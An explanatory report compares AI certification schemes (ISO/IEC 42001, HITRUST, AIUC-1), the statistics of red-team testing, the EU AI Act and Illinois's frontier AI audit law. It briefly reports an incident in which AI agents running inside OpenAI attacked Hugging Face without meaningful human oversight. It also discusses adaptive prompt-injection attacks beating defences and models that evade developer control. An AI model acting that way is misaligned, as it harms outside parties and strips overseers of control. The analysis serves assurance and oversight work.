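HITRUST argues that ISO/IEC 42001 shows how a company manages AI, not how well it protects AI. In a comparison of the two certificates, HITRUST points out that ISO auditors sample evidence, so they may never test some controls. Unaccredited bodies can also issue certificates, and buyers can't easily tell a rigorous audit from a lax one. Two certified companies could therefore have very different levels of security. In a companion article, HITRUST adds that governance frameworks do not require testing of AI systems in use.

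The criticism is mostly fair, but HITRUST overstates the contrast with its own scheme. It claims that a company must implement every applicable HITRUST AI control, with "no selective control adoption or selective testing". But a company can pass an ai1 assessment with some requirements entirely unmet, and HITRUST's assessors also sample evidence.

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 reply that it serves a different purpose. In his independent review, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who teaches at the SANS Institute, advises buyers of AI agents to check for both certifications, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management around the agent. Schellman (2026) also calls the two complementary, although it earns fees from auditing against both.

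ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, addresses the complaint about lax audits by setting requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. According to EVS (2025), Estonia's standards organisation, it ensures that auditors have specialised knowledge and clear rules. This helps only if an accreditation body holds the certifier to those rules, so a buyer should still check that the certifier is accredited.

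The best argument for a management system is that no fixed list of controls can include every harm a particular product might do. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to look for those harms itself, and to look again as its products change. It also covers communication failures, such as the one inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A procedure for reporting concerns might have helped if staff had used it and managers had paid attention.

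HITRUST assesses AI governance through its AI Risk Management Assessment, which has 51 controls. The assessment draws on an ISO guide to AI risk and on NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. A company that completes it receives a report but no certificate, so HITRUST certifies AI security but not the wider management of AI risk.

### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents, such as a program that answers customers' calls and can issue refunds. AIUC attached the July 2026 version to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. This version has 51 requirements in six domains:

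| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, keep customers' data separate |
| Security | 10 | Detect hostile inputs, stop agents from exceeding their authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers and unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for failures, vet model suppliers, keep logs |
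| Society | 2 | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction |

AIUC-1 differs from HITRUST mainly in its testing. A company can meet HITRUST's red-teaming requirement by running its own tests once a year. AIUC-1 requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for harmful, off-topic and invented answers, unauthorised actions, and any other risks the company has identified. A clinic could learn something from these tests about how often the patient-summary tool makes things up. However, the requirements do not set a maximum failure rate. AIUC holds that the organisation using the agent should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

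Some requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review and giving people a way to intervene in real time. Some controls within the mandatory requirements are also supplemental, such as human approval before an agent takes a sensitive action. HITRUST, by contrast, requires a design that lets humans intervene. A certified agent may not have a person watching it, so a buyer should ask which optional requirements the company chose.

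AIUC updates the standard every quarter. Early in 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. Frequent updates suit a technology that changes quickly, but two certificates from the same year may not cover the same requirements.

Certification involves two companies besides the customer:

1. An auditor checks the controls by examining evidence such as code, settings and logs.
2. AIUC runs the technical tests.
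3. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.
4. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and the controls come up for review once a year.

AIUC also accredits the auditors. Schellman became the first in February 2026. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November, after AIUC observed its audit of Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. BSI also offers the audit of controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, independent accreditation bodies decide which certifiers are competent.

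Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products count as agents and which to certify. It can also decide which tools and data to include. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a deployment is properly controlled. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate covers the agent it plans to use, with the same model and tools.

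### ElevenLabs and its 5,835 tests

ElevenLabs makes AI voices and a platform that other companies use to build agents that talk to their customers. In February 2026 it announced the first insurance policy for AI voice agents that relies on an AIUC-1 certificate. The certification process includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and mishaps based on real AI failures. ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, "confirming their robustness", but it does not say how many tests they failed.

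More than three million agents run on ElevenLabs' platform, and customers set them up for many different jobs. The company says that agents built on the platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification". One customer, whose agent answers questions about property, earned its own certificate in four weeks.

This resembles inheritance, because a customer benefits from safeguards that its supplier has already built. The remaining 25% presumably includes what the customer's agent knows and is allowed to do. An agent that can only describe a flat is much less risky than one that can also take a deposit, even if both use the same voice and filters.

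### What thousands of clean tests can show

Even if an agent passes 5,000 independent tests that are representative of the conversations it will have, its true failure rate could be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up.

If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that it passes *N* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, a tester sets this chance at 5%:

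(1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%.

If the true failure rate were above 0.06%, 5,000 tests without a failure would have less than a 5% chance of happening, so the tester can state with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.06%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of tests, gives almost the same answer but does not work well for small samples. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should be allowed to act without human approval, calculates that the failure rate could still be as high as 25.9% after ten runs without a failure.

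| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 |
| 5,835 | 0.05% | about 510 |

A single failure in 5,000 tests would raise the limit from 0.06% to about 0.095%.

Whether 600 failures in a million are tolerable depends on the failure. Giving a caller the wrong opening hours is a nuisance, but reading out another customer's bank balance is much worse. A buyer therefore needs results for each kind of failure, and these are less precise because each is based on fewer tests. If ElevenLabs's 5,835 tests were spread evenly over the 14 categories, each category had about 417. A clean result in one category would only put an upper bound of about 0.7% on its failure rate.

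The number of tests also varies between certificates. UiPath, which sells office automation software, earned AIUC-1 after more than 2,000 tests covering several products. Its certificate looks the same as ElevenLabs's, but a clean result would support a weaker claim than it would for ElevenLabs.

Testing works well for fairly common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if an unacceptable system causes harm in 1% of cases, 299 clean tests are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. AdvBench, a public set of test prompts, has 520. Rarer harms require more tests, and ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million conversations would take about three million clean tests. Test results can therefore provide little evidence about the rare catastrophes in AIUC-1's society domain.

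### When the limit stops applying

The 0.06% figure depends on assumptions that a real certification is unlikely to meet in full.

**Similar tests.** Testers often create many tests by rewording a smaller number of scenarios. If 5,000 tests were 100 scenarios in 50 versions each, and the agent tended to pass or fail all versions of a scenario together, the result would be little more informative than 100 independent tests. The limit would then be about 3%, or 50 times higher. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) raises a similar problem with figures from AI developers. One OpenAI result, for example, came from repeated attempts at a single task, which can't be treated as independent trials.

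**Repeated tests.** ElevenLabs describes its customer's certification as a combination of testing and "agent hardening". Testing is meant to lead to fixes, but if a tester then reruns the tests that the agent failed, a clean result shows mainly that the fixes work on those tests. The tester needs new tests to calculate a limit.

An agent may face different conditions in use than in testing. AIUC bases its scenarios on past incidents, but real callers may have a bad line or ask about a product launched after the tests. Real use can also be easier for the agent, since simulated attacks are harder to handle than most ordinary calls. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* warns that if a human reviewer was rejecting an agent's bad actions during a trial, a clean record is evidence of the reviewer's performance rather than the agent's. The agent may do worse once it works alone.

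Attackers adapt their inputs rather than choosing them at random. Suppose one input in 5,000 gets past an agent's safeguards. A set of 5,000 random tests has more than a one-in-three chance of missing every such input, but an attacker who finds one can use it on every call.

Recent research on prompt injection has repeatedly found that defences that stop nearly all of a fixed set of attacks do much worse when attackers can see what happened and revise their text. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), some of the defences that had looked strongest let through up to half of such attacks. The researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases already known to be vulnerable, so this result probably exaggerates the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks.

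**Changes to the agent.** The quarterly retests improve on a yearly assessment, but a vendor can replace the model the day after a retest. AIUC recommends a new, targeted assessment after changes to an agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions or customers, among other things. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask for evidence from the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

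### Mathematical certificates

Researchers also use "certification" in a different sense, to mean a mathematical guarantee about a model. According to *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), these guarantees mostly concern models that sort inputs into classes, such as one that labels skin images as cancerous or benign. An attacker may be able to reverse the label by changing the image so slightly that a doctor would not notice. A certificate guarantees that no change below a certain size can reverse the label.

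One method, called randomised smoothing, works as follows. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and has the model classify them all. The most common label wins. The further ahead the winner is, the larger the change it can withstand:

*r* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*a*) − Φ⁻¹(*b*))

Here *r* is the size of the change, σ is the amount of noise, *a* is a cautiously low estimate of the winning label's share, and *b* is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, *a* is 90% and *b* is 10%, *r* is about 0.64. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker could alter each of 10,000 pixels by up to 0.0064 without changing the label.

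The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, which no set of tests can match. But it covers only one image at a time and one type of change, so it may not cover rotating the image. The label could also be wrong. A melanoma that the model calls benign can receive a certificate, and so can an image an attacker has already altered. Cullen and colleagues point out that a model that gave the same answer to every input would earn a certificate every time.

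An assessor's certificate covers far more, such as a whole product and the company behind it, but it rests on samples and judgement. A buyer who sees "certified robust" should ask the seller which type of certificate they mean.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate that falls between the two. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Software would then estimate an upper limit on the model's true failure rate without access to its inner workings. Levy and Perl borrow the idea from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

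The software's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer on networks of about 300 neurons, which are tiny by current standards. Levy and Perl do not claim that the method covers deliberate attacks, and the method depends on good sampling, as AIUC's tests do.

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST and AIUC-1, the proposal would take the decision about acceptable risk away from the vendor. If a health regulator allowed the patient-summary tool to omit an allergy in at most one summary in 10,000, the vendor would need about 30,000 representative summaries without such an omission to show compliance.

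### An insurer that writes the standard

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC likewise has more business if more companies pass. Some of those companies also help develop the standard, including UiPath and ElevenLabs, both "technical contributors".

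AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them stricter, because AIUC would lose money if certified agents caused expensive accidents. The description of *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, a podcast with one of the founders, describes the tester as having "skin in the game". This is a good argument, within limits. A SOC 2 auditor does not pay when a client is breached, and neither does HITRUST. An insurer also sees the claims, so it should learn over time which controls prevent losses.

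The strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. The same podcast links the insurance to the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, refers to "leading insurers" that offer the cover. If those insurers carry most of the risk, they would bear most of the losses from a weak standard, and AIUC would suffer only later, if they stopped trusting its certificates.

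Insurers can also protect themselves without making a standard stricter, by capping payouts, charging more or refusing certain customers. Armilla, a specialist insurer that tests AI models before it covers them, avoids medical diagnostics and mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). An insurer loses money only when someone makes a claim, and a caller who misses a deadline because of an agent's wrong answer may never find out why, let alone sue.

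Insurance cover is not evidence that a product is safe, either. Michael von Gablenz, who runs AI insurance at Munich Re, told Newsmax that no technical measure can fully prevent a model's errors. Munich Re insures AI companies anyway, because an insurer only needs to charge enough to cover the expected losses.

AIUC stands to gain if those losses appear large. In July it published a report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in ordinary policies that were not priced for it. Some people in the industry consider such warnings exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Rajiv Dattani, an AIUC co-founder, answered that businesses can't adopt AI until someone has measured and managed the risk.

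Claims data could eventually settle much of this. If certified companies made fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy, as in the British study of Cyber Essentials, that would be better evidence than any number of simulations. The first policy for voice agents is less than a year old, so it is too early to make that comparison.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that dependence on a few assurance providers or testing methods could lead to "correlated false confidence". The warning applies to AIUC-1 because AIUC runs the technical tests for every certificate. If its scenarios missed a type of failure, every certified agent could have the same undetected weakness.

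### Support from established bodies

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR Registry is a public list of cloud and AI providers' security credentials. It already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and since June 2026 companies have also been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) presents the mark as a way for buyers to find providers with independently tested agents. But the Alliance, which also publishes the AI Controls Matrix, is one of AIUC-1's technical contributors, so it has a stake in the standard.

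The AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, followed in October. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC describe their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accountants must follow professional rules on independence, which could make the audit of controls more reliable. Those rules would not remove AIUC's conflict of interest if it continued to run the tests and sell the insurance.

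## The EU AI Act and Illinois's audit law: what a security certificate counts for

Security certificates such as HITRUST's and AIUC-1 are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act and an Illinois law impose duties on AI companies whether or not they hold one. Both laws treat security as one duty among several. Under the AI Act, a cybersecurity certificate can count towards only part of one requirement, and no suitable scheme for AI appears to exist yet. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check how they follow a safety plan, which covers security as one of ten subjects.

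### Seven requirements for high-risk AI

The AI Act reserves most of its product rules for "high-risk" systems. These include some AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, such as hiring staff or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements:

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
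| 10 | Use suitable data to train and test the system |
| 11 | Write technical documentation that shows compliance |
| 12 | Make the system keep logs |
| 13 | Give the organisations that use the system clear information about it |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it |
| 15 | Achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and **cybersecurity** |

Cybersecurity is therefore one of three subjects in one of seven articles. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Article 15 requires systems to withstand outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against poisoned data or models, inputs designed to mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. HITRUST's list of threats is much the same, so a company with HITRUST's AI certificate would already have some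 useful evidence.

Robustness is related to cybersecurity but broader. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that a model's outputs can change in unwanted ways with or without an adversary. A hospital's triage tool might rank a patient with chest pain too low because someone planted a misleading sentence in the notes, or because a nurse used an abbreviation the model had not seen. The patient waits too long in both cases, but only the planted sentence is a security failure.

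Article 9 also goes further than HITRUST's red-teaming requirement, which has no pass mark. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, according to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. The provider chooses the thresholds but must set them before testing, so it can't find that its tool misses one heart attack in 20 and then set that as the acceptable rate.

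### What Article 42(2) gives a certificate holder

The AI Act offers providers some presumptions of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a presumption shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to show that a system does not comply.

Article 42(2) offers this shortcut to holders of cybersecurity certificates. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 42*, three conditions apply:

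1. The system has a certificate, or a statement of conformity, under a scheme that the EU set up through its Cybersecurity Act of 2019.
2. The EU has published the reference in its Official Journal.
3. The certificate covers the cybersecurity requirement in question.

If a scheme tested for poisoning but not for attacks on confidentiality, authorities would presume only that the system resisted poisoning. The provider would have to prove the rest in another way. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, states that the presumption does not affect the requirements on accuracy and robustness.

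HITRUST, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 are not EU schemes, so none of them gives a provider the presumption of conformity. A provider can still include the results in its technical documentation as evidence, but it would have to persuade the authorities that its system complies, rather than leave them to show that it doesn't.

No EU certification scheme for AI cybersecurity appears to exist as of early December 2026. The first scheme under the Cybersecurity Act, EUCC, covers computer products in general and grew out of the certification of products such as chips and smart cards.

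### The missing cybersecurity standard

Providers can also gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the Commission has asked for, checked and cited in the Official Journal. The Commission requested AI standards in ten areas, one of which is cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still a draft, and Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government site, lists it as under development. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), published the English version in May and took comments until mid-July. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers technical and organisational measures for keeping high-risk AI systems secure throughout their life.

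EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act to be listed in the Official Journal, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It gives companies a recognised way to organise their compliance work, but it does not establish whether a system can resist an attack. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not carry the same recognition, because the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's rules on quality management.

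A high-risk AI system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, and meets that law's conditions. In July 2026 the EU repeated this rule in the AI Act itself to make it more visible. The rule covers only cybersecurity, and it does not apply to medical devices, which the Cyber Resilience Act excludes.

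### When the duties begin

The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU adopted it the following July, less than a month before the deadline. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for the listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
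| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. No provider has to meet Articles 9 to 15 yet, so a company that advertises an "AI Act compliant" high-risk system in 2026 is describing its own preparations.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that system without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't significantly changed.

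### An example: a certified triage tool

Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that reads a nurse's notes and ranks emergency patients by urgency. It holds a HITRUST r2 with the AI certificate. Emergency triage is one of the Act's listed uses, and the tool is probably also a medical device, which puts it in both categories. Under the July regulation, the company follows the medical device procedure, and the assessment must include the AI Act's requirements. But the regulation is unclear about which start date applies, so a cautious company would prepare for December 2027.

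Now suppose that the EU had a scheme for AI cybersecurity, and that the tool held a certificate covering every part of the cybersecurity requirement. The company would still have to:

- **Manage risks.** It must work out how a wrong ranking could hurt a patient, set limits in advance (for example, on the share of heart attacks that the tool ranks as non-urgent), and test against them. It must consider whether the tool is likely to harm children, whose normal heart rates differ from adults'.
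- **Check its data.** A tool trained only on records from large city hospitals may do badly in a rural one. If the company trained and tested it on data that reflects the setting where hospitals will use it, Article 42(1) gives a separate presumption for part of this duty.
- **Document the system.** Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.
- **Keep logs.** The hospital needs to be able to trace a ranking afterwards.
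- **Inform the hospital.** The instructions must explain how accurate the tool is and when staff should not rely on it.
- **Allow oversight.** A nurse must be able to overrule a ranking.
- **Prove accuracy and robustness.** The checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, from a German research institute, includes documented error rates and tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

The company also needs a quality management system, for which it could use EN 18286.

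Some of these duties may shrink. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. Medical device law already requires risk management, so it is an obvious candidate.

If the tool runs on another company's model, the Act requires the supplier and the triage company to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the triage company needs to comply. The July regulation added fines for breaking this rule. The supplier's help does not reduce what the triage company has to prove about its own tool, and the triage company cannot inherit the supplier's scores as it can under HITRUST.

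A hospital should also ask when the company first sold the tool. If the first sale was in early 2027, a private hospital could buy the same version in 2029 without anyone having assessed it against Articles 9 to 15. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change and end the exemption, but that example is not in the regulation. Security updates would be easier to defend as minor changes.

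### Who Illinois's law covers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in early July 2026, regulates the companies that build the most powerful models. It applies to "frontier developers", which train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties, including the audit, apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The triage company would not be covered, but the company that supplies its model might be.

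The law is mainly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
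- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

This definition excludes a chatbot that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline and a triage tool that fails one patient at a time. The Hugging Face break-in involved the kind of conduct the definition covers, since AI agents attacked another company without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the threshold. A developer would still have to consider whether similar behaviour could do much more harm next time.

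From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Another of the ten is the cybersecurity of unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The law gives no certificate any special status, but a SOC 2 report or HITRUST certificate could be evidence on this subject if its scope included the systems that store the weights.

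The Illinois law's rule on internal use fills a gap in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's SOC 2 report covered its products but not the research systems where the agents were running. Under the law, a developer's framework must address models that get around oversight inside the company, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of such risks, normally every three months.

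### What the auditor must examine

Starting in 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains the framework, the public reports on new models and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
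- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

The auditor does not have to decide whether the models are safe. If a framework sets a high threshold for calling a model dangerous, and the developer applies it faithfully, the auditor can report full compliance. The audit also does not cover the duties to report incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the law.

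The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These rules might exclude an arrangement like AIUC's, in which the company that tests a customer also sells it insurance. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as with SOC 2, and can choose another one the next year. The law sets up no body to license or inspect auditors, and no central reviewer checks their reports the way HITRUST checks its assessors' work.

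Auditors must have access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict their notes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. SOC 2 reports, by contrast, usually go only to customers who ask for them. Developers can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what they removed as far as those concerns allow. It is less clear whether state officials can get an unredacted copy. One provision gives them the report "with redactions, upon request", while another protects unredacted copies in their possession from public disclosure.

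A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

### How California and New York differ

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the models for the Illinois law, and all three cover essentially the same companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines for California and New York.

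| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |

The audit is Illinois's main addition, as the law firms Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and Latham & Watkins (2026) point out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a broader shift from self-reporting by developers to outside verification of their reports. In California and New York, outsiders can read a company's framework but must rely on the company's word, an incident or a whistleblower to learn whether the company follows it.

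If Illinois designates a federal law or guidance document with equivalent requirements, including audits, developers can comply with that instead of the state law.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

An audit against a company's own framework is only as demanding as the framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, who all worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management for AI, published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 judgements.

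The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company using the best practice found among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%.

| Subject | Median score | Score with the best practice of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
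| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Most of the 12 companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Plans for models that escape human control were also weak and often described research the company hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

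These scores measure what a company has written, so a careful company with a short document would score badly. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They took their benchmark from an earlier paper whose lead author was Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, so the low marks partly reflect SaferAI's own view of good practice. Companies may have revised their frameworks since the study came out in December 2025.

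The wording of the frameworks matters most for an Illinois auditor. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor can hardly find that a company broke a promise to consider something. Because the law penalises companies that break their frameworks, it gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that promised to pause whenever a model passed a certain test could face a penalty for carrying on, while a competitor that promised to "take appropriate measures" would be safe. The law does require developers to publish their reasons when they make a material change, so outsiders could at least see when a promise was removed.

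### Are the criteria ready?

One objection to safety audits is that they have come too early. A SOC 2 auditor works from established criteria and can check, for example, whether a company reviewed its access rights in March. There is no agreement on how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer must stop, or on how to estimate that likelihood. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but these cover how to gather evidence and reach an opinion, not how much danger from an AI model is too much. A clean report could therefore give the kind of false assurance that Khlaaf warns about. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

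A counterargument is that outside assessment helps produce the criteria. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a specific measure, others find it harder to call that measure impractical, and that when an assessor records exactly what is missing, every company can use the findings. Illinois's auditors will have to publish their methods and recommendations, at least in redacted form, so later auditors can reuse or criticise them. The EU instead planned to set standards before imposing duties, but the standards were late, and it postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months.

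The reply is more convincing for some subjects than others. Together, the best practices of the 12 companies score 75% on governance, and the researchers suggest this is because AI companies can copy governance from other industries. An auditor could already check whether someone has the power to stop a dangerous test and whether warnings reach that person. An ordinary auditor who traced a few warnings through OpenAI might have found the communication failure that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

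Risk analysis is harder, as the 39% suggests. More audits won't quickly show how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, because even thousands of clean tests are weak evidence about very rare events. Auditors can check that a developer ran its tests properly and acted on the results. But they have no agreed limit to compare the results with, and most developers have not clearly defined one of their own.

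Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit than the one in Illinois, with findings that would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. This would suit models that change several times a year better than an annual report would. But the audit would also cover social effects, so it would require criteria for more subjects, some of them as unsettled as catastrophic risk.

By 1 January 2029, and every year after, Illinois's emergency management agency must report on the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the law. By then the first audit reports should be public, and the agency will be able to see whether different auditors judged similar promises the same way.
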